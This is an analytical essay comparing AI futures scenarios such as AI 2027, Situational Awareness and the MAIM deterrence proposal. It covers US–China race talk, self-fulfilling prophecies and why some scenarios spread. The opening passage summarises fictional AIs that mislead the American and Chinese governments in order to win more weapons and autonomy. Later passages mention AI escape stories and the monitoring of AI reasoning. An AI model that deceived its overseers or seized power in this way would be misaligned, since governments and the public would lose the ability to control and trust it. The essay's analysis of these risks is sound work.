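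The AIs then use the rivalry for their own ends. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more weapons and more freedom to act. The two sides eventually make peace through Consensus-1, an AI that serves neither government.

The story isn't evidence that officials would behave this badly, because its authors wrote both sides of every conversation. But it exposes a gap in Aschenbrenner's argument. Even if superintelligence comes soon and decides wars, China could steal it, and private companies couldn't protect it, a race could still end in disaster for both countries if nobody has learned to control the AI.

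The slowdown ending is much closer to his position. The president uses the Defense Production Act to merge the leading American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain loses its entire lead while rebuilding its models safely, but regains it because it has five times DeepCent's computing power. This is roughly what he means by cashing in a lead. By the end, a coup has removed the Chinese government, and most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control.

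In *AI 2027*, even this success depends on who runs the merged project. Its committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because researchers can now read the AIs' reasoning, so an order to be secretly loyal to one person would be hard to hide.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also see superintelligence as a national security matter, but they think a bid for dominance would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

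Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate China. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project in either case. It could secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. If American leaders expect this, they have less reason to try to build superintelligence, and the same reasoning restrains China. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

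To keep deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain in advance how they would respond to each step of an escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. It also recommends two other policies. Countries would track AI chips as they track uranium, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The United States would make more of its own chips and adopt AI-enabled weapons, so that it stayed strong without trying to dominate.

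MAIM's main weakness is that a government has to know when to strike. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that produces a better coding assistant, whereas an incoming missile is hard to mistake for anything else. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor observable to outsiders. A country could start a war over an ordinary product if it strikes too early, or find that the system already has copies elsewhere if it waits too long. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds for a strike and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical fix.

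Sabotage may also merely delay a rival. In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks do no serious damage because DeepCent has cut its systems off from outside networks. In the slowdown ending, later attacks slow Chinese progress by 40%, which would stretch a 12-month project to 20 months. Bombs would do more damage to a data centre, but a nuclear power might treat them as the start of a war. *AI 2027* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* where China considers going to war to force a mutual slowdown. Neither government backs down, partly because neither wants to be seen as giving in.

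MAIM may be more useful as a reason to negotiate. A government that expects sabotage would have an incentive to let inspectors confirm that its data centres were doing nothing alarming. But much of the safety would then come from the inspections, and the threat of sabotage would serve mainly to make governments accept them.

In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND drew up a broader list of five "hard national security problems" that AGI might create: wonder weapons, large shifts in power between countries, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. A policy that helps with one of these can make another worse. A secret American project might win the race for wonder weapons and keep AI out of terrorists' hands, but it would frighten China and leave fewer people watching for an AI that acts on its own. Openness between rivals could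 reduce instability, but published research could help terrorists. Aschenbrenner puts the most weight on wonder weapons, *AI 2027* on AI systems that act on their own, and the case for MAIM on instability.

### Who gets a say

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | An authoritarian state with superintelligence | Misaligned AI that gains power during a race | A bid for dominance that leads to war or loss of control |
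| Main actor | The US government, leading other democracies | OpenBrain, the White House and the AIs | The leading AI powers |
| Role given to China | An opponent to beat, then to bargain with | A thief and competitor that repeatedly seeks a slowdown | A rival that can deter and be deterred |
| Recommended action | A government project with a long lead | None, since it is a prediction | Deterrence, control of chips and domestic strength |
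| Who has little say | The public, and states outside the coalition | Allies, smaller states and, in the race ending, the public | Smaller states |

Allies play the largest part in Aschenbrenner's plan. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their chip industries, and other NATO members would add industrial strength. Countries outside the coalition would get a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted restrictions. He doesn't discuss what would happen if India or Brazil wanted different terms.

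In *AI 2027*, the United States keeps its most advanced AI secret even from its allies. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only a release outside the company as deployment, so Britain learns nothing about the models OpenBrain keeps internal. The allies are furious when they find out, and hold summits to demand a pause. In the slowdown ending, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily as they become irrelevant.

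The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China have already disrupted supply chains around the world and could wreck progress towards global rules on AI safety. CNAS wants Washington to avoid unnecessary limits on other countries' choices. But it also advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first, so third countries would have to deal with two powers that each planned to steal the other's AI.

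Voters play a larger role in *AI 2027* than in the other two documents. They distrust OpenBrain and protest against AI, and in the slowdown ending, public pressure is one reason the committee votes to slow down. In the race ending, most Americans support negotiating with China, but the president listens to OpenBrain instead.

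## Whether stories of a race help to cause one

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks all take seriously the prospect of a contest between the United States and China over superintelligence, though they disagree about how it would end. Some critics worry that telling American officials about such a contest helps to start it.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of effect a self-fulfilling prophecy. One of his examples was a run on a sound bank. People hear a false rumour that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it doesn't keep enough cash to pay everyone at once. A prophecy can also defeat itself. If the government hears the rumour and guarantees every deposit, people have no reason to withdraw their money.

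A scenario can fulfil itself only if decision-makers believe it, act on that belief, and make the outcome more likely by doing so. With a race, the third condition depends on another government. American officials who believe China is racing might spend more on AI and refuse to negotiate, but there will be no race unless China's leaders respond in kind.

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for one way that belief leads to action. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and measures that people would normally reject become acceptable. The size of the threat doesn't determine whether this happens. Gideon Futerman, a critic of the race to superintelligence, gives the example of a coal power station whose smoke kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power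 station. But if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a realistic response.

### A prediction that argues for itself

In 2024 Futerman accused Aschenbrenner of securitising AI on behalf of the United States when he should have done so on behalf of everyone. By Futerman's count, *Situational Awareness* uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to all humans. These counts are crude, since an author can discuss a danger to everyone without using the words "humanity" or "existential".

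Futerman also objects that Aschenbrenner presents a choice as a prediction. If superintelligence costs as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, perhaps only a government could pay for it, and a government would pay only if it saw AI as a matter of national survival. By persuading officials to see it that way, Aschenbrenner would help bring about the government project he claims to foresee.

This argument has weakened since 2024, because American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres without a government project. They might reach superintelligence even if no official ever treated it as a national security issue. Futerman's complaint about alternatives has held up better. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words. He rules it out because of the race, then justifies racing by saying that a pause is impossible.

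### The lesson of the Baruch Plan

Futerman relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears at the University of Toronto for evidence that the national framing does harm. Sears examined ten cases in which people tried to get the great powers to treat something as a threat to all of humanity. He found that these attempts failed when the powers put national survival first and competed for supremacy. The attempts succeeded, at least partly, with the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

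One of the failures was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet government didn't want to give up building a bomb until the Americans had given up theirs, and the Americans wanted working controls first. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Scientists who had favoured international control lost influence to officials who wanted to stay ahead.

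Futerman thinks an agreement on superintelligence could be easier to reach than one on atomic bombs, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Neither country would have to give up a weapon that the other lacked, and neither can be sure of winning a race. But its absence also makes agreement harder, because many officials today may regard superintelligence as science fiction, whereas in 1946 everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Restricting AI would also take a popular product away from people, unlike restricting bombs.

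It is also doubtful that the national framing caused the failure in 1946. The Soviet bomb programme had begun during the war, and the two governments had many other reasons to distrust each other. That distrust could explain both the framing and the failure. Some of the successes were also easier to achieve. Companies could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and armies didn't need them to win wars. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme even after signing the ban on such weapons.

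One reader also noticed that Sears counts an attempt as a failure only if states don't deal with the danger, so failures are dangerous by definition. Futerman agreed that he had worded this part badly. The claim that national framing leads to failure does need evidence, and ten cases that differ in so many ways can't establish it.

History is more useful for judging Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and use part of it for safety work. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb, and it continued after the German effort failed. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. Officials who fear a rival may not notice that they are ahead, or may not slow down if they do.

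### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the United States has an opponent in this race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote his conclusion that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they largely agree.

China wants to lead in AI, and a 2017 government plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh claims only that China is not racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on their joint research.

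| What one would expect in a race to superintelligence | What the article reports about China |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is a national goal | The main national strategy, AI+, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence |
| The government commits itself to a route | The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI |
| The state gathers computing power for one project | The government has made no concerted move to do so |
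| Officials describe AI as a decisive weapon | The main planning agency compares it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet |
| Companies spend on an American scale | Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI |

However, the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. In 2024 China set up a third state-backed fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Zhipu's $2 billion is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies can afford, although their American competitors still spend far more.

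The purpose of this spending is unclear, because a country that can't rely on buying American chips needs its own for cars, phones and ordinary data centres. The evidence in the table is also an incomplete guide to China's intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is why China isn't racing, it might start once it has more chips. A secret project also wouldn't appear in public plans.

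The United States doesn't always behave as if it were in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

In September 2026 the *New York Times* quoted President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, after he met Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The American government also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. According to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

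The agreement is evidence against the fear that years of talk about a race would make cooperation impossible. But the two governments have so far agreed only to talk, which is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The agreement also doesn't show that China isn't racing, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated throughout their arms race.

Overall, the public evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the narrow question. China is competing hard in AI, but it hasn't organised its government or computing power around reaching superintelligence first.

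### Race talk before the scenarios

The recent scenarios came too late to have started the race talk in Washington. The Chinese plan alarmed American officials and defence companies in 2017. That year, according to reporting cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

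The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and 20 months before Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. After ChatGPT, some officials became convinced that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner presented these ideas vividly to the public, but they were already circulating in the government.

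Some officials who reject those ideas still talk of a race. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Biden's officials had wanted to win by keeping chips from China, whereas Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Officials have justified both policies as ways to win the race, so belief in a race can't by itself explain what a government does.

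The slogan has been more consistent on regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The ban did not become law. A year earlier, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests claimed it would "let China take the lead on AI".

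Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race but still thinks it is a mistake to abandon rules in order to win it. He notes that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up rules that might protect it for years. But he can't tell how many of the rules' opponents would have supported them if nobody had mentioned China, since companies usually have their own reasons to dislike regulation.

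### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When scientists warned about the ozone hole, governments restricted the chemicals responsible and avoided much of the predicted damage. A frightening AI scenario could likewise lead governments to prevent what it predicts. *AI 2027* could both discourage and encourage a race, since it gives governments a reason to slow down (an AI takeover) and a reason to hurry (a Chinese company two months behind).

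The effect therefore depends partly on what readers remember. According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a discussion of one critic's essay, people mostly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China. The critic cites Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it, but one reader can't show how most readers understood the scenario.

The journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about self-fulfilling prophecies in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). She raised the possibility that an AI trained on stories of AI takeovers might learn to behave like the AIs in them, and that people in the technology industry might read a dark story and decide to build what it describes.

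Kokotajlo was not very worried that an AI would take over because it had read *AI 2027* in its training data. He compared such an AI to a Moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board a rocket built by people who let them in. Similarly, he would remove the scenario from the training data but still wouldn't trust the AI.

He took the other possibility more seriously and said it kept him up at night a bit. He feared that companies would use *AI 2027* to raise money, and would cite China or a careless competitor as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. But he thought they would find another excuse if the scenario didn't exist, and that the public needed to know where AI was heading. He argued that if a bus is driving towards a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate.

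These two answers are in some tension. If companies would do the same things without *AI 2027*, someone could argue that governments and voters would too. Kokotajlo could reply that companies already know what they want, while most other people haven't made up their minds. That is plausible, but a president who sees a rival country racing may wrongly take the warning as a reason to race too.

Staying silent about these scenarios also has drawbacks. Kokotajlo told Sun that many employees of AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy building AI to write about it. If outsiders kept quiet as well, the companies would understand the danger much better than the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Those officials would also keep hearing about China from lobbyists, who have been talking about a race since 2017. A writer who worries about encouraging a race can reduce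 that risk without keeping quiet, for example by stating how uncertain China's intentions are.

### Do dramatic scenarios serve the companies?

The critic who writes as SE Gyges makes a related charge against *AI 2027*, suggesting that someone who wanted investors to give OpenAI $40 billion could simply read them the scenario. It mentions OpenBrain more than a hundred times, and the only competitor it names, DeepCent, never catches up. Gyges bases the charge on a reading of the text and doesn't offer evidence that any investor reacted this way.

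One reader of *AGI probably not 2027* objected in a comment that OpenBrain doesn't stand specifically for OpenAI, but conceded that casual readers could easily think so. Another pointed out that Kokotajlo held similar views before he joined OpenAI and had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to keep his integrity. This is a good answer to the accusation that he promotes OpenAI for money. But a story can help a company even if its author doesn't want it to, as Kokotajlo admits when he worries about investor pitches.

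Academic studies have made broader versions of the charge. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines "deep hype" as a long-running promise to transform civilisation that people can hardly check now. His theoretical paper sorts statements and documents from prominent promoters of AGI under nine kinds of uncertainty, such as when AGI will arrive, what it will be worth and how it will affect rivalry between states. He argues that both hopes and fears about AGI attract investment and make private control of it seem necessary.

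The idea fits vague promises of abundance better than it fits *AI 2027*, which attaches dates and numbers to its claims, some of which its authors have graded. It applies more to the scenario's account of superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't measure how investors or officials responded to the statements, so his paper explains how hype might work but doesn't show that it did. He also places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing in May, although the letter came out in March. The error is small, but the order matters because he is describing how one event led to the next.

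In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed three texts chosen to represent different views of AI: MIRI's account of the danger of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with present harms. They compared what each text said about the future, society, technology and human control. They argue that such stories can make AI's course seem inevitable and so narrow the choices that governments consider.

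None of the three texts is a scenario, and they can't show what governments did after reading them. MIRI is also hard to accuse of treating a race as inevitable, because it wants governments to halt dangerous AI development and must therefore think they can.

Aschenbrenner has a more direct financial interest. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he launched a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion. He gains if people believe in the AI boom and keep paying for it. But he would also lose money if he were wrong, so the fund is some evidence that he believes what he wrote.

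### Belief, action and effect

Belief has the best evidence of the three conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Journalists at Axios who spoke to senior Biden officials in January 2025 reported that every conversation came back to China. This shows that officials believed in some kind of race, but they had believed in one for years before AI 2027 described a race between the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent.

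There is also good evidence that people have acted on the belief in a race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI cited competition with China to argue for more spending. That competition was also a central reason for the export controls. Most of this happened before the scenarios came out, so it shows what race talk in general can do but is weak evidence of any one document's effect.

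The evidence is weakest for the effect on China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening declaration of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Futerman and Ó hÉigeartaigh fear this kind of effect, but this is one person's account. Export controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips, which could make it a more capable rival even if its leaders never aim for superintelligence.

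Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold. The evidence would be better if China's leaders decided to pool the country's computing power for a superintelligence project, and documents or testimony showed that American talk of a race had persuaded them.

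## Why some scenarios reach a large audience

Some AI scenarios have reached people far outside the field, while others, including the British government's, seem to have circulated mainly among officials and specialists.

### Counting the audience

A few weeks after *AI 2027* launched in April 2025, the AI Futures Project wrote in a post about reactions to it that almost a million people had visited the website. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later put the number for the first few weeks at "something like a million". It probably got this figure from the AI Futures Project, so it doesn't independently confirm the first.

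People who visit a scenario's web page may not read the scenario. *Europe 2031* (2026), a later work in the same style by Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, describes how Europe loses control of its future as AI advances. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, gives its length as nearly 20,000 words, or about 80 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Many people who open a page that long will leave well before the end.

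Videos brought *AI 2027* to people who never opened the website, and more people may know the scenario from a half-hour summary than from the text. By the time of the AI Futures Project's post, 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Video adaptations have since had "millions of views", according to 80,000 Hours, which made one of them.

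View counts on social media are larger still, but they mean less, because a view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which warned that AI would soon take over most work done on a screen. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views and 53,000 likes on X, or about one like for every 620 views.

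The evidence for the official scenarios' reach is about their use. The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that people had used its first set "widely across government" and still regularly asked for it. This is the office's own account, and it wrote the set mainly for government departments and AI policy experts, so a few hundred officials could be a good audience. The coverage was also specialised. Whittaker, a lawyer, summarised the first set for a law firm's website in *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*. Three weeks after the second set's release, Global Government Forum, a publication for civil servants, reported on it in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

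The table compares some of these works on three features that people often credit for the success of *AI 2027*. Shumer's essay isn't a scenario, but it is a useful comparison because it spread so widely.

| Work | Audience | Best-known author came from OpenAI | Year in the title | One main story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Wide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Situational Awareness* | Wide, to judge by the many published replies | Yes | No | No |
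| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Wide | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Europe 2031* | Wide in European technology and policy circles | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | Very wide | No | No | No |
| *AI 2030 Scenarios* | Mainly officials and specialists | No | Yes | No |
| *Advanced AI: Possible futures* | Intended for policymakers | No | No | No |

Every one of these features is missing from at least two of the widely read works, so none of them is necessary.

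### Insiders and forecasters

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which meant giving up shares worth millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours tells this story when it introduces him, which gives listeners a reason to think he knows what AI companies are doing and isn't working for them.

But insiders' warnings don't always spread. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares posts by three people who resigned from AI companies over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Coxon was not the most senior person to have given such a warning, and his argument wasn't obviously new.

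Kokotajlo had also written a fairly accurate scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. It appeared on a specialist forum when, as Astral Codex Ten recalled, only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI. OpenAI hired him a year later. The scenario made his name within the field, and other people could use it to introduce him to everyone else.

The account of Kokotajlo's forecasting record became simpler as it spread. Alexander's launch post for *AI 2027* mentions errors in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, but says the scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. The 80,000 Hours video introduces Kokotajlo with four successful predictions, including the rise of chatbots and controls on chip exports. It says he is known for being "very early and very right" and doesn't mention his errors in this introduction.

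A forecasting record probably helped *AI 2027* get journalists' attention, since they need a reason to choose one prediction over another. It can't explain the success of Shumer's essay or *Europe 2031*, neither of which relied on one.

A story can even spread under the name of someone who didn't write it. The Thai news site MGR Online investigated a viral account of AI escaping human control in 2027, in which three billion phones ring at once on 9 June and display the word "goodbye". People were sharing it as the work of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, apparently because someone had decided that the story needed an expert's name. Hendrycks had written a paper in 2023 about how competition might favour selfish AI systems, but it contained none of these events.

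### Dates and stories

A near date makes a scenario feel urgent and gives people a simple question to argue about, but a year in the title is not enough to draw a large audience. Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI 2030 Scenarios* in the same month as *AI 2027*, and the British report reached a much smaller audience.

The British narrative "AI Disrupts the Workforce" describes the world of 2030 under headings such as capability, safety and use, with a question for policymakers after each part. Many people lose their jobs and protests follow, but no single decision determines the outcome. *AI 2027*, by contrast, ends with a committee that has to choose whether to keep using Agent-4, and readers can make the choice themselves before they find out what happens.

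*Europe 2031* has two main characters. One works on AI policy at the European Commission and can't get her superiors to take the danger seriously, while the other makes a fortune with a start-up in California. The scenario aims to make readers feel AI's effects "in your bones".

One of those authors, Daan Juijn, had also co-written the Centre for Future Generations' set of five scenarios with Özcan and colleagues eleven months earlier. That set had its own publicity, including a press release from the Centre headlined *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. But Schaefer reports that *Europe 2031* was the one that became the talk of technology circles in Brussels.

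This is about the closest available comparison between telling one story and telling several, because the two works share an author, a subject and much of their intended audience. It suggests that a single story helps a scenario reach more people. But *Europe 2031* also had different co-authors, a professional writer and a more alarming message, and it appeared after AI had improved for another year.

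Writing a scenario as a story is not enough to reach a large audience. The AI Futures Project held a contest for alternative scenarios, and Kokotajlo said in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that it attracted only about 15 entries, most of them very weak. Anyone who looks only at famous scenarios will miss entries like these and overestimate how much the format helps.

### Is fear enough?

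The most popular scenarios are frightening, so fear may explain their success. The Government Office for Science has some evidence on how people respond to bleak futures. For its 2023 scenarios, it commissioned the research company Thinks to hold workshops in three places with 32 people, chosen for their varied backgrounds and views on AI. Each person attended one workshop in person and another online. They discussed all five scenarios, judged how plausible each was, and suggested what governments and companies should do.

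Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, and agreed that safety mattered more than making AI more capable. Their reactions varied by scenario:

| Scenario | How plausible participants found it | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; to some, already beginning | Fear of accidents and of terrorists using AI |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, for most | Worry about job losses and inequality |
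| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if government regulates badly | Fear of fraud, and a sense of powerlessness |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Views differed | The most open fear of the unknown |
| AI Disappoints | Views differed | Relief; this was the scenario they preferred |

One participant liked the last scenario because "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

The researchers had told participants that the scenarios focused on risks, which may have made risks easier to talk about. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios. The study had only 32 participants and a hurried schedule, so it can't show how common these views were in Britain, and the office called for larger studies. It also didn't test whether participants would share a scenario with a friend.

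Even so, this example suggests that fear alone doesn't explain why a scenario reaches a large audience. All five scenarios were designed to be challenging, and several scared the participants, but the set never became a public event as *AI 2027* did. Frightening content may help a scenario spread once people have started reading it, but something else has to get them to start.

### Writing, publicity and retelling

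*AI 2027* took far more work than its predecessor, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo estimates in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that he spent two months working half-time on the earlier scenario, whereas five people worked full-time on *AI 2027* for more than half a year. That is about one person-month of work compared with at least 30. The team spent part of the last couple of months on the website and on Alexander's repeated rewrites. The finished site offered the story as text, audio and video.

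*Europe 2031* followed this example closely. It calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration and credits the journalist Tom Chivers with turning "a dry scenario into an engaging story". Chivers also recorded the audio version, and another helper worked on media outreach. Most of the contributors worked in their free time, with limited funding for things like a website and translation, so a scenario doesn't need a large budget to do well.

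A scenario can reach a large audience without being well written. Shumer's essay had 33 million views, though one editor dismissed it as "AI-generated word salad", according to Mediaite. Some of those views came from people sharing it to complain.

After the launch of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and he and Lifland spoke to Lawfare, which has a podcast on national security law. Few people follow both Beck and Lawfare, so these appearances reached largely different audiences. Members of the team also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. On YouTube, one presenter went through the scenario page by page in a video that drew 575 comments.

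It is hard to say how much of the audience this publicity created. Producers invite guests whom people are already talking about, so an interview can result from attention as well as attract more. Endorsements can also result from attention. As evidence of the scenario's importance, the 80,000 Hours video cites Vice President Vance's remark that he had read it, but he made the remark weeks after the launch. In the exchange that *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes, he adds that he hadn't listened to the podcast, so at least one important reader read the scenario without hearing the interview.

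*Plan A* would make a better test because it shares its best-known authors with *AI 2027* and could build on that scenario's fame. The group gave the story to Axios first, and Axios introduced the authors by pointing to the success of *AI 2027*. Semafor called *Plan A* "not light reading" and compared parts of it to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Semafor's writer wondered whether an optimistic message about prosperity might sell AI safety better than fear had.

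Kokotajlo replied that the group had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. His answer is surprising, given how much his previous scenario owed to presentation. But a plan has to explain how inspectors would find chips, which is harder to make exciting than a theft. Comparing visitor counts for the two websites over the same number of weeks would show whether a famous author can attract as many readers to a recommendation as to a prediction of disaster.

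### Mood and timing

By 2026 the public was more worried about AI than when the first of these works appeared. Lichtenberg thinks this is the main reason Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. Polls found that most Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills.

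These polls measure opposition to data centres, though, and people can oppose those because of noise without expecting AI to kill everyone. The timing doesn't fit every case either. *AI 2027* attracted its first million visitors almost a year before opinion turned. Sharma's resignation and Shumer's essay both appeared in February 2026, in the same public mood, but the essay had about 33 times as many views. The Government Office for Science published its second set on 15 June 2026, the same month as *Europe 2031*. Worry may make the public more willing to read about AI, but it doesn't determine which pieces they read.

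The views of a smaller group may matter more. Many people who work on technology in Europe already thought Brussels was too slow and cautious. "For many people, we said the quiet part out loud," Juijn told Schaefer. People have a reason to send a scenario to their colleagues when it states a complaint that many of them share privately.

*Europe 2031* also benefited from lucky timing. Two days after the scenario was released, the American government told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its latest Fable model. The scenario had Europe losing access to leading models in 2029. That date was three years too late, but the error helped because journalists could now cover the scenario as news.

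Luck can also play a part because people copy one another. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because it is familiar, and repeat it themselves, making it more familiar to others. A well-timed post or a share from a popular account can be enough to start a cascade. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of a scenario's audience is weak evidence of whether it is right.

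Shumer's reaction fits this explanation. He says in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* that the essay went "way more viral than I ever possibly imagined". He would have been less surprised if he had known a reliable way to reach a large audience.

### How the criticism spread

The AI Futures Project encouraged criticism and then publicised it. It invited sceptics to bet against the scenario and announced the first two bets in its post about reactions to *AI 2027*. Diego Basch bet $100 that superhuman coders would not arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit staked $800 against the group's $100 that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander or a colleague, writing in the post, called the eight-to-one odds "criminal" and thought the group was practically giving Kulveit money. Bets like these gave critics something to write about besides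 whether they liked the story, and kept people talking about the scenario.

The same post answered several objections. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, had calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17% or more. The post accepted this figure but noted that the computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% increase in cost is equivalent to only about six weeks of growth.

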